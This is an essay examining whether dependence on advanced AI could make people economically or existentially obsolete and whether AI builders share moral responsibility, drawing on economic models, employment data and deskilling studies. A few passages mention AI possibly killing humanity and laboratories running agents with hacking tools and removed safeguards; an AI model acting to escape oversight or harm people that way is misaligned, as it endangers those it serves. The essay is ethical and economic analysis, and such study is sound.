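# Human Obsolescence Through Dependence on Advanced AI, and the Complicity of Its Builders

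## What the argument says

Human obsolescence through dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible future in which machines do nearly all the work that societies now rely on people to do, nobody can switch the machines off without serious loss, and people lose their income, their influence or their secure existence. Many who fear this future also hold that the people who build advanced AI are partly morally responsible for it. The forecast draws on economics, political theory and AI research. Whether the builders share responsibility is a question for ethics, where philosophers have long disputed how to blame individuals for a result that very many people produce together.

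The worry is older than the electronic computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that "we are ourselves creating our own successors" and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He added that if it was already impossible to destroy the machines, that proved the servitude had begun. Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) grew out of the letter.

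In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised both the forecast and the question of what part builders like him play in it. He wrote that scientists and engineers, caught up in discovery, often fail to understand what their inventions will lead to, and that he had known of the moral dilemmas of weapons research but had not expected to face them in his own field. The passage on dependence that troubled him most came from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy condemned the crimes but found some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski supposed that people would hand decisions to machines simply because the machines' decisions turned out better, without meaning to give up power and without the machines seizing it. As society grew more complex, the decisions that kept it running would become too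 hard for people to make, and by then switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. AI comes to do nearly everything for which the economy, the state and other institutions now need people.
2. People and institutions become unable to do without it.
3. People then lose their income, their influence over society, or their survival.
4. This loss is bad.
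5. The builders of advanced AI contribute to it knowingly and voluntarily.
6. No excuse cancels their responsibility.

The conclusion is that the builders share moral responsibility for the loss. "Builders" covers everyone who funds, directs or carries out the development of advanced AI. Many work at frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

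The premise about dependence adds a separate point to the argument. Dependence means reliance on a system that one can no longer give up without serious loss, so people who depend on the machines cannot readily take their old tasks back. If they could, they could reverse a change that went badly, and the threat of doing so would give them some power over whoever ran the machines.

### What it means for people to become obsolete

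The philosopher John Danaher gives the fullest analysis of obsolescence in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* (2020). He defines it as the state of no longer being useful or used, always relative to some goal or standard. A thirty-year-old computer may still run its word processor well but be obsolete because newer machines serve its owner's purposes better and it no longer fits the software and networks around it. Human obsolescence is likewise a mismatch between what a person can do and the standards their society sets. Danaher asks readers to take the term neutrally, as implying no judgement about a person's worth.

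The mismatch can arise in three ways. A person's own capacities may decline through accident, illness or old age. The standards may change, as when the Church loses influence and a Catholic priest becomes less socially useful. Or rivals, human or mechanical, may improve until performing as well as ever is no longer enough.

Digital computers replaced the "human computers", people who did arithmetic for scientific and military research in their heads or with pen and paper. These people were as good at arithmetic as before, but the machines raised the expected performance beyond anything a person could reach. After that, as Danaher notes, nobody had an incentive to train the next generation in the skill. This matters for the premise about dependence because a society that stops teaching a skill cannot quickly go back to it, so replacement may turn into dependence without anyone deciding that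 it should.

AI is primarily an improved rival to people, but it can also bring about the other causes of obsolescence. Danaher's example is driving. If driverless cars turn out to be safer and cheaper than human drivers (he calls these "big caveats"), employers will drop their drivers. The standard may change too, with custom and law coming to treat human driving much as they now treat speeding, or even drink-driving. How hard such a change hits people depends on how fast it happens, whether they can retrain, and whether society can find other outlets for their abilities.

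Danaher also sorts obsolescence by whether it is real or only believed to be real, and by how much of life it covers. He treats both as matters of degree, and combining them gives four forms.

| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Uncertain: people fall short of the standards in nearly every activity | Plausible: a society assumes that its old people have nothing to contribute |
| **Narrow** | Has happened: the human computers | Has happened: employers wrongly assume that older or disabled workers cannot do a job |

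The case Danaher doubts is actual, general obsolescence. He calls it "not a coherent concept" in his abstract but only "uncertain" in the body of the article. He gives two reasons. People keep finding new purposes to serve, so there is no fixed list for machines to exhaust. People also value some activities for their own sake. Chess tournaments remain popular, for example, even though machines have long beaten people at chess. Friendship and family life resist obsolescence for the same reason.

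He still leaves the question open. A few people lose nearly all their capacities, though seldom because of technology. Comparison with more able people can spoil even activities people pursue for their own sake. And a society whose institutions revolve around paid work may adapt too slowly to offer anything else, which would leave some people generally obsolete in practice, whatever they could do in principle.

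The doubt weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because the first premise requires only that people become obsolete in the functions that give them income and influence. Chess gives its players satisfaction, but it does not pay most of them, and a circle of friends has no influence over a government or company that no longer needs any of them. Obsolescence of this kind is far wider than what happened to the human computers, but narrower than uselessness in every activity. Danaher's observation that people can always find new purposes is a better reply to the premise that the loss is bad, and he goes on to argue for a culture that embraces obsolescence.

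### Economic and existential obsolescence

Obsolescence depends on a standard, so the word can refer to two quite different fears. Economic obsolescence, where the standard is price, means that human labour can no longer earn a living wage because machines do the work more cheaply. Existential obsolescence means that humanity permanently loses control of its future, or its existence, because nothing important relies on people any longer. The standard in this case is whatever keeps an economy, an army or a state running.

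Neither condition guarantees the other. In a passage that Joy quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. But he added that governments collect taxes and could use them to support human populations "in high style" on the fruits of robot labour, perhaps for a long while. People would then be economically obsolete but comfortable, as long as governments kept the power to tax the robots' output and a reason to share it. People could also keep earning wages after the important decisions had passed to machines.

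Kaczynski's passage also describes a case in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and everybody else becomes superfluous. Most people would then have lost their income and influence, and perhaps their lives. Under the definition above, this is not existential obsolescence as long as the elite survives and stays in charge, although the difference might matter little to those outside it. Evidence of lost jobs or falling wages therefore bears directly on the economic fear, but linking it to the existential one takes further argument about taxation, political power and who controls the machines.

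Some writers make the moral charge on economic grounds alone. In *Stop calling it inevitable* (2026), Hoque objects to the heads of AI companies who warn that their technology will destroy office jobs on a large scale, as though they were observing a force of nature. He replies that "they are the force". He borrows a comparison from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which a kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents and that the parents should therefore pay the ransom. The argument is valid, but the kidnapper is in no position to make it because he created the crisis. The comparison is a good one for what company heads may decently say, but it does not establish that mass displacement will come, or how much of it any one company would cause.

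### Causal and moral responsibility

In the charge against builders, "responsibility" means accountability, the relation between people and their conduct that makes it proper to hold them to account for it, usually with praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this sense from obligation, as in the remark that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine.

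It also differs from causal responsibility, which is having brought something about. A young child can cause harm without being open to blame, and sometimes so can an adult. If someone flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect, their ignorance may well excuse them. So showing that builders cause obsolescence, if they do, is only the first step in a case against them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists three conditions for moral responsibility. The person should have a causal connection to the outcome, usually with some control over it. They should have been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and they should have acted freely. The fifth premise, that builders contribute knowingly and voluntarily, combines all three conditions, and a defender of the builders can contest "contribute", "knowingly" and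 "voluntarily" separately.

Some builders have said themselves that they know the risks. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who heads work at Anthropic on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Hubinger and Marks in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* carries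 the same statements.

The statements give some support to the fifth premise, because someone who believes that a switch has a one-in-ten chance of setting off an explosion cannot claim they had no reason to expect one. But the statements concern extinction, while much of the argument concerns a slower loss of usefulness and influence, which an engineer who worries a good deal about extinction might never have considered. A few posts by employees also cannot establish what everyone in the industry believes, even if Marks is willing to generalise about his colleagues.

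Philosophers also disagree about what blame is for, which matters when the harm still lies ahead. Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, justified blame by its effects, because it gives people a motive to act differently in future. On that view, blaming builders makes sense to the extent that it can still change what they do. R. Jay Wallace objected that this leaves out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a particular person for a past wrong. P. F. Strawson had earlier tied resentment to the quality of will others show towards us. We resent an injury done out of contempt far more than the same injury done by accident. If Strawson is right, a builder's indifference to a danger would count against them, and a sincere effort to reduce it would count in their favour, though it might not excuse them entirely.

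### Accepting some premises and rejecting others

The conclusion needs all six premises, but a person can accept several of them without accepting the rest. For example, machines might take over most work while societies deliberately preserved human skills, so that nobody came to depend on the machines. Or people might depend on AI, as they now depend on electricity, without losing anything important.

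Others accept the change and deny that it is bad. Butler ended his 1863 letter with a call to destroy every machine, but also predicted that people would probably be better off as the machines' domestic animals than in their present wild state. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy over dinner that humans would merge with robots gradually and that people would get used to it. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, attributes a more radical, utilitarian outlook to many people in AI development. That outlook aims for the greatest total wellbeing of all sentient beings, so it could recommend replacing humankind with blissful AIs. This is a critic's description of opponents. If any builders do hold the view, they are disputing the argument's fourth premise more than making excuses.

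Someone can also accept that humans will become obsolete, deplore it, and deny that the builders are complicit. Danaher observes that companies can rationally adopt automating technology to gain an advantage over their rivals, and that communities and governments have similar reasons, partly because they associate the technology with economic growth. The regulators who might stop the process are therefore part of it. If obsolescence comes about in this way, everyone may have acted sensibly given their position, and it is not obvious that an engineer at a frontier laboratory deserves more blame than the customers, voters and ministers who wanted the product. A defender of the argument has to explain what distinguishes the builders, which might be their knowledge or their closeness to the decisions.

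Newport shows that one can also make the moral charge without the forecast. He does not believe that agents built on language models (programs that repeatedly prompt a model for the next step and then carry it out) can become superintelligent on their own, because he finds the models' abilities too limited and uneven. He still calls the laboratories reckless for giving such agents hacking tools, removing their safeguards and letting them run for days without supervision. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop this work with almost no effect on their projected revenue, though he gives no figures. If he is right, that would weaken any claim that commercial pressure forces them to do it.

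Without the forecast that people will become obsolete, the remaining charge is that builders are running a grave risk of making them so. A drunk driver who gets home safely has done wrong by endangering others, but is not responsible for a death, because nobody died. Similarly, builders could deserve blame for running the risk even if people never become obsolete, but they would not share responsibility for an outcome that never happened.

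## How AI could remove the need for human labour

Machines have taken over people's work for centuries, yet most working-age adults still have jobs. The first premise is that AI will come to do nearly everything institutions now need people for, and anyone who accepts it has to explain why AI would affect jobs differently from earlier machines. The usual explanation is that earlier machines left new work for people to do, while AI might do the new work as well.

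### How automation creates work as well as destroying it

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a new machine usually takes over only some of them. For example, a bookkeeper at an accounting firm might spend half the day adding figures and the other half querying entries that look wrong. A calculator cuts the hours each set of accounts takes, so the firm needs fewer bookkeepers to produce the same number of accounts. It also makes accounts cheaper, so more businesses order them, and somebody has to query the doubtful entries in each extra set. Querying now limits how many accounts the firm can produce, so people good at it become more valuable. Whether the firm ends up with more bookkeepers or fewer depends on how many more accounts customers want at the lower price. In the longer run, technology also creates new tasks, such as programming the machines.

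*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for checking before they join the product). The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how it changed among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The researchers' main estimate links AI use to a smaller increase, 1.46-fold, and two alternative methods gave weaker results. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so other firms would probably see smaller gains.

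Once code took little effort to write, checking it became the bottleneck. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The firm in the bookkeeping example would have needed more people to do the querying. This company's staff did review more, but it mostly turned to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reversals of earlier changes did not grow as a share of all pull requests, although this crude measure would miss many defects. In less than a year, AI had created extra work for people and then taken over much of it. Engineers were still in demand, since total volume grew faster than output per developer, which implies that more people were contributing code.

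*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that the same could happen to new work in general. It divides jobs into "atomistic" tasks, far smaller than anything in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. The paper argues that, at this level, a new occupation only recombines old tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, asking for it, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before the job existed. AI that had mastered the basic tasks could then do a new job as soon as somebody invented it. The paper's model assumes that the basic tasks never change, an assumption the paper illustrates but does not test.

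### The comparison with horses

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief put Butler's comparison with horses in economic terms, suggesting that human labour might lose its place in production as horses did on farms when tractors arrived. The horses were as strong as before, but farmers had kept them mainly to pull things, and tractors did that better. A farmer could still have found odd jobs for a horse, but once its work was worth less than its feed, there was no commercial reason to keep it. Economic obsolescence would put people in the same position, because their labour would still have some value but would not earn them enough to live on.

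People differ from horses in ways that weaken Leontief's comparison. Displaced farm workers could learn factory and office jobs, which no horse could do. People can also own machines or, as Moravec suggested, live on taxes from them, as long as they keep enough political influence. But retraining helps only if AI does not learn the new job first, so the comparison depends on whether it does.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

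In Korinek and Suh's model, automation could raise wages for a long time and then lower them. Tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold of complexity that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement one another, so more of one is of limited use without more of the others.

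At first automation makes labour more valuable, because machines take over the simpler tasks and people concentrate on the complex ones that now limit production. As machines become able to do more complex tasks, the same number of people are left with fewer tasks to do. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks can use, and the rest must compete with machines for work. Since workers in the basic model are interchangeable, everyone's wage then falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

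Wages can collapse well before machines can do every task. In Korinek and Suh's model, labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the quantity of machines and L the quantity of labour. They start with 4.6 units of machines per unit of labour and 61% of tasks automated. If the stock of machines never grew, wages would collapse once 82% of tasks were automated. By their formulas, the wage would fall by almost two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output at the start to 0.5 after the collapse. Investment in more machines postpones the collapse by making labour scarcer relative to machines, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

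They simulate four versions of the race. Two of them reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Keep rising, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
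| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay at their floor. Korinek and Suh assumed the dates, taking the 5 and 20 years from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. The results also depend on what else goes into production. When they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. When they let machines automate research as well, the returns to every factor rise, including wages.

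### The ceiling on wages

For work that AI can do, its cost puts an upper limit on what an employer will pay a person. Suppose an AI costs c dollars an hour and produces a units in that time, while a person earns w dollars an hour and produces h units. A unit costs c/a from the AI and w/h from the person. The employer has a reason to hire the person only if w/h is no greater than c/a, which means that

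w ≤ c × h/a

Suppose an AI makes 10 units an hour and a person makes 1. If the AI costs $1 an hour, each of its units costs $0.10, so the person can earn at most $0.10 an hour. If computing power is so scarce that the AI costs $200 an hour, each of its units costs $20 and the person can earn up to $20 an hour, even though neither has become more or less productive.

The ceiling holds only where the AI's work is as good as the person's, and c has to include everything the employer spends to get a usable result. At He and colleagues' software company, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. By April 2026, spending on the tool per pull request had risen more than tenfold to roughly $19, not counting the time of the people who directed and checked the work. AI output therefore does not automatically become cheaper for a firm that uses more of it.

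Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a long-run version of the ceiling for a world with AGI and ever-growing computing power. In that world, a person's wage depends on how much computing power it would take to reproduce their work and what that computing power could produce elsewhere. The person in the example saves the employer a tenth of an AI-hour, so they can earn up to a tenth of what an AI-hour costs. Skills that take little computing power to reproduce therefore earn little. Korinek and Suh point out that an arithmetic operation takes a basic computer a single step but takes the human brain a great deal of effort. A human computer who could only do sums would now have a wage ceiling of practically zero.

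Labour's share of income falls towards zero in Restrepo's model because computing power grows faster than the number of people. He cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, that the world's computers can together perform about 10^21, and that they might one day perform 10^54. He still concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI, since a tiny share of an enormous income can be a good income. Workers would then not be economically obsolete, whereas wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's baseline. Both models tie the wage to what machines could earn in the worker's place, but this is more than workers earned before in Restrepo's model and less in Korinek and Suh's. The higher average could also hide lower wages for many people whose skills are cheap to copy. Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

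### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about mass redundancy with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because the surgeon can spend the time saved on surgery. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version about humans and ants. However far AI surpasses people, its time will have other uses, so it may still be better off leaving some work to people.

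Comparative advantage gives people a reason to expect some wage, but whether they could live on it depends on the price of computing power. In the example of the ceiling, when an AI-hour costs $200 because other buyers have valuable uses for it, the person can earn up to $20 an hour by freeing some of the AI's time for those buyers. When an AI-hour costs $1, the principle still holds and someone may still hire the person, but for at most ten cents an hour.

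There is some reason to think the price of computing power would not fall. An AI that became twice as productive at everything would also be worth twice as much per hour, so c and a would rise together and the ceiling would not change. In Restrepo's model, even unlimited growth in computing power does not lower its price, because there is always equally productive work for the extra capacity to do. But in Korinek and Suh's extension, where land or minerals are in fixed supply, each additional machine earns less than the last, which lowers wages, while the fixed resource earns more. People would then pay more for land out of smaller wages, much as Moravec feared when he imagined robot industries bidding up the price of space.

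Restrepo also rejects the idea that trade would leave some work to people alone. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Energy, food and science are likely examples. If only people did such work, its quantity would stay fixed and hold back the whole economy. AI therefore takes it on too, though people may keep doing it alongside AI, earning the value of the computing power they save. He notes that Ricardo's own example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. A large country may produce both goods and set their relative price, and AI would be in that position.

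Other work is "supplementary", meaning that the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality and customer support as examples, and some of this work may stay human. He calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that "much of today's work" will escape automation because it is not important enough to replace, although Fortune (2026) reported the paper as arguing this about most human work. The possibility is also less reassuring than it sounds, because in his model such work stays human when so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low for AI to be worth the expense.

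### Work that people want done by people

The ceiling does not apply if the customer is paying for the work to be done by a human. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep growing even after full automation became possible.

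Restrepo doubts that the human touch matters so much. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the world's best, was available at any hour and never tired, or would keep a sick child from better medical care because a machine provided it. He assumes that enough computing power can make up for whatever the machine lacks. This is persuasive about medicine, where patients mostly want to get well. It is much less persuasive where citizens want one of their own to judge them in court, or where worshippers believe that a person must lead their service, because more computing power does not make a machine human.

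It is unclear how many people could make a living from jobs in which customers might still want a human, such as priest, musician or companion. Everyone who had lost other work would be competing for these jobs, and the customers would need incomes of their own. If most income went to the owners of computing power, demand for these workers would depend heavily on the owners' tastes and on what governments could tax.

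### What AI can do now, and what has happened to jobs

By April 2026 about 90% of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company were labelled as AI-written. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in codebases begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a 2025 study covering a wider range of work, in which AI matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. Laboratories have released stronger models since then, so the figure probably understates what AI can now do. However, a job includes working out what the tasks are as well as doing tasks that somebody else has defined.

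*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, provides some of the most detailed evidence on employment. It uses US payroll records from the company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could speed up or take over their tasks, and compares employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other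 three groups. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The details fit the idea that AI is replacing beginners. Firms hired fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but did not dismiss them more often than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay hardly moved. If AI had reduced the most that firms would pay a beginner to below the going salary, firms would probably either cut starting pay or stop hiring at that salary, and the payroll data look more like the second. But pay may adjust slowly, and the figures leave out bonuses and shares.

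Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, and their own checks give reasons for doubt. The most exposed occupations also employ the most graduates. Adjusting for this reduces the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, from 18 percentage points to 9. This adjustment may be too large, since AI could be replacing what universities teach. The size of the effect in the wider economy is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but 2 in a large national survey, and the survey estimate is consistent with zero. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT, although the later decline took them well below their earlier level.

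Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work rather than AI. Beginners need supervision and learn from the colleagues around them, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire them. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, so the two causes are easy to confuse. Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed the two factors separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When they analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero.

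The timing gives their explanation some support. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, although they are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

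However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the same divergence among jobs that people cannot do from home. When they applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They suspect that much of the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records. Remote work and AI may also both contribute. Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic broke junior jobs into routine pieces that machines could later handle. Lambert and Schindler say that their results do not rule out strong effects of AI and concern only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

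Even if AI caused the whole decline, it would fall far short of economic obsolescence. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the decline directly affects fewer than 6 workers in every 100. Total employment in that age group was only about 2% lower than in November 2022, and it had grown in every older group. Economic obsolescence would mean that people of all ages, across most occupations, were losing work or seeing their pay fall and could not find other work that paid enough to live on.

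Today's employment and pay figures are weaker evidence about the future than about the present. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise before they collapse, so in the early years employment and pay would look healthy, much as they would under business as usual. A clearer warning would be a fall in hiring and pay among experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI while their industries were still expanding.

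## How people and institutions come to depend on AI

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads scans. At first its doctors read every scan themselves and then look at what the AI has marked. They are using the AI, and if it failed they would carry on much as before. A year later the hospital books twice as many patients, on the assumption that the AI will do the first reading. It now relies on the AI, and a failure would mean cancelled appointments. If the hospital eventually has too few people who can read scans unaided, it depends on the AI, since giving it up would leave patients undiagnosed. The argument's second premise is that people and institutions will come to depend on AI in general in this way.

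Heavy use is therefore weak evidence of dependence. The engineers at He and colleagues' software company may still know how to write and check code, but without AI there would probably be too few of them to handle all the code the company now produces. An organisation can come to depend on a machine even if nobody in it has lost a skill.

### How delegation turns into dependence

Dependence usually starts when someone hands a task to a machine because the machine does it better or more cheaply. People then stop practising the task, so their skill fades and newcomers never learn it. Meanwhile, the organisation rebuilds its procedures around the machine, hires people with other abilities and promises customers faster work. These changes make it harder to go back to doing the task without the machine.

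In the hospital's case, suppose that reading scans with its own doctors would cost h dollars a year, and that returning to this arrangement would cost a further one-off sum, R, for recruitment, retraining and the backlog in between. If the managers spread that sum over T years, they will go back only if the AI's yearly price, p, satisfies

p > h + R/T

Say the doctors would cost $2 million a year and the managers look five years ahead. In the first year, when R is only $0.5 million, the hospital would give up the AI if its price rose above $2.1 million a year. Ten years later, most of the doctors who could read scans unaided have retired, and R has risen to $10 million. The hospital would now keep the AI at any price below $4 million a year, twice what its own doctors would cost. It would accept lower accuracy or worse terms for the same reason. Competition between suppliers might keep the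 price down, but the hospital would still need one of them.

Each decision that leads to dependence on AI can be reasonable. Keeping some doctors in practice costs money every year but helps only if the AI fails, so a manager with a tight budget has good reason to cut it. A hospital that pays for training may also lose the doctors it trains to other hospitals. Every hospital benefits from a national reserve of trained doctors, but each would prefer the others to pay for it. If they all reason this way, the reserve disappears, even if every manager would have voted to keep it. Joy saw a similar pattern in how people develop technology, where "small, individually sensible advances" add up to great power and great danger. A government could keep the reserve by funding or requiring the training, as long as it acted before the last people able to teach the skill retired.

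### Forster, Bainbridge and Kaczynski

In his short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), E. M. Forster imagined where this might end. People live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. Its attendants know their own duties but nobody understands the whole, so people serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". When the music develops faults and the artificial fruit goes mouldy, people complain for a while and then get used to it. Eventually the Machine's repair apparatus breaks down too, nobody can mend it, and the underground civilisation dies. Forster's people delegated for comfort and carried on long after the comfort had gone, much like the hospital that pays $4 million for work worth $2 million.

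*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described part of this process in industrial plants, where designers automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so even an experienced operator may lose them after years of only watching. But operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. They also struggle to keep watching. Even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens, and operators who have to log the readings can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

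Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never acquire. She thought that checking a computer's decisions could be impossible if the company had installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. An operator could then judge only whether a decision looked acceptable.

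Bainbridge did not think this was inevitable. She suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. At one plant, operators were so keen to keep control that they switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. But she also noted that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. A manager will find that expense very hard to defend after ten years without a failure. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to the problems she described in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, arguing that society as a whole had become highly dependent on complex technology.

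Kaczynski's passage makes a forecast about the whole of society. Joy had more reason than most to dismiss it, since one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter. But he showed the passage to other friends and watched their reactions when they learned who had written it. This was fair, because Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether people who delegate their decisions can later regain control of them. Forster and Bainbridge also described much of the same process, without any violent purpose.

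The passage begins by supposing that machines can do everything better than people, so it is at least as uncertain as the first premise. If they can, people would plausibly "drift into a position of such dependence", for the same reasons as the hospital. Kaczynski then concludes, less convincingly, that people would have to accept all of the machines' decisions, because turning the machines off would be suicidal. Turning off every power station would also kill a great many people, yet governments still overrule electricity companies. People who could not do without AI might still reject a particular decision or replace one system with another. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if the systems are so interdependent that changing one would make the rest fail, or if people have also lost the ability to recognise a bad decision. Bainbridge's point about checking gives some reason to fear that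 they could lose that ability.

### Experiments on skill

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experienced workers' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare 795 unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. In these unaided examinations, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. When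 the endoscopists used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was better than their unaided rate in the same months but no improvement on the rate before the AI was introduced.

These endoscopists had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they can hardly have lost their skills in three months. Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that they had come to rely too much on the AI, the journalist Sasha Rogelberg (2025) reports. He and his co-authors suggest that doctors used to its prompts become less focused and less motivated without them. If so, their performance might recover fairly soon after the AI was removed for good, which would make this a case of reliance more than dependence.

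The study may not have measured an effect of AI. The centres' caseload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The decline was also largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, which might have fallen back towards the average anyway. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that endoscopists learn from such systems in the long run.

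Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems, but most involve people learning something new. Bastani and colleagues ran one with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. One group practised maths with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. Another used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school involved. A third group had only their books and notes. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's maths, according to PsyPost. Pupils did better on the practice problems with AI. But once the researchers took it away, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had worked without AI. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

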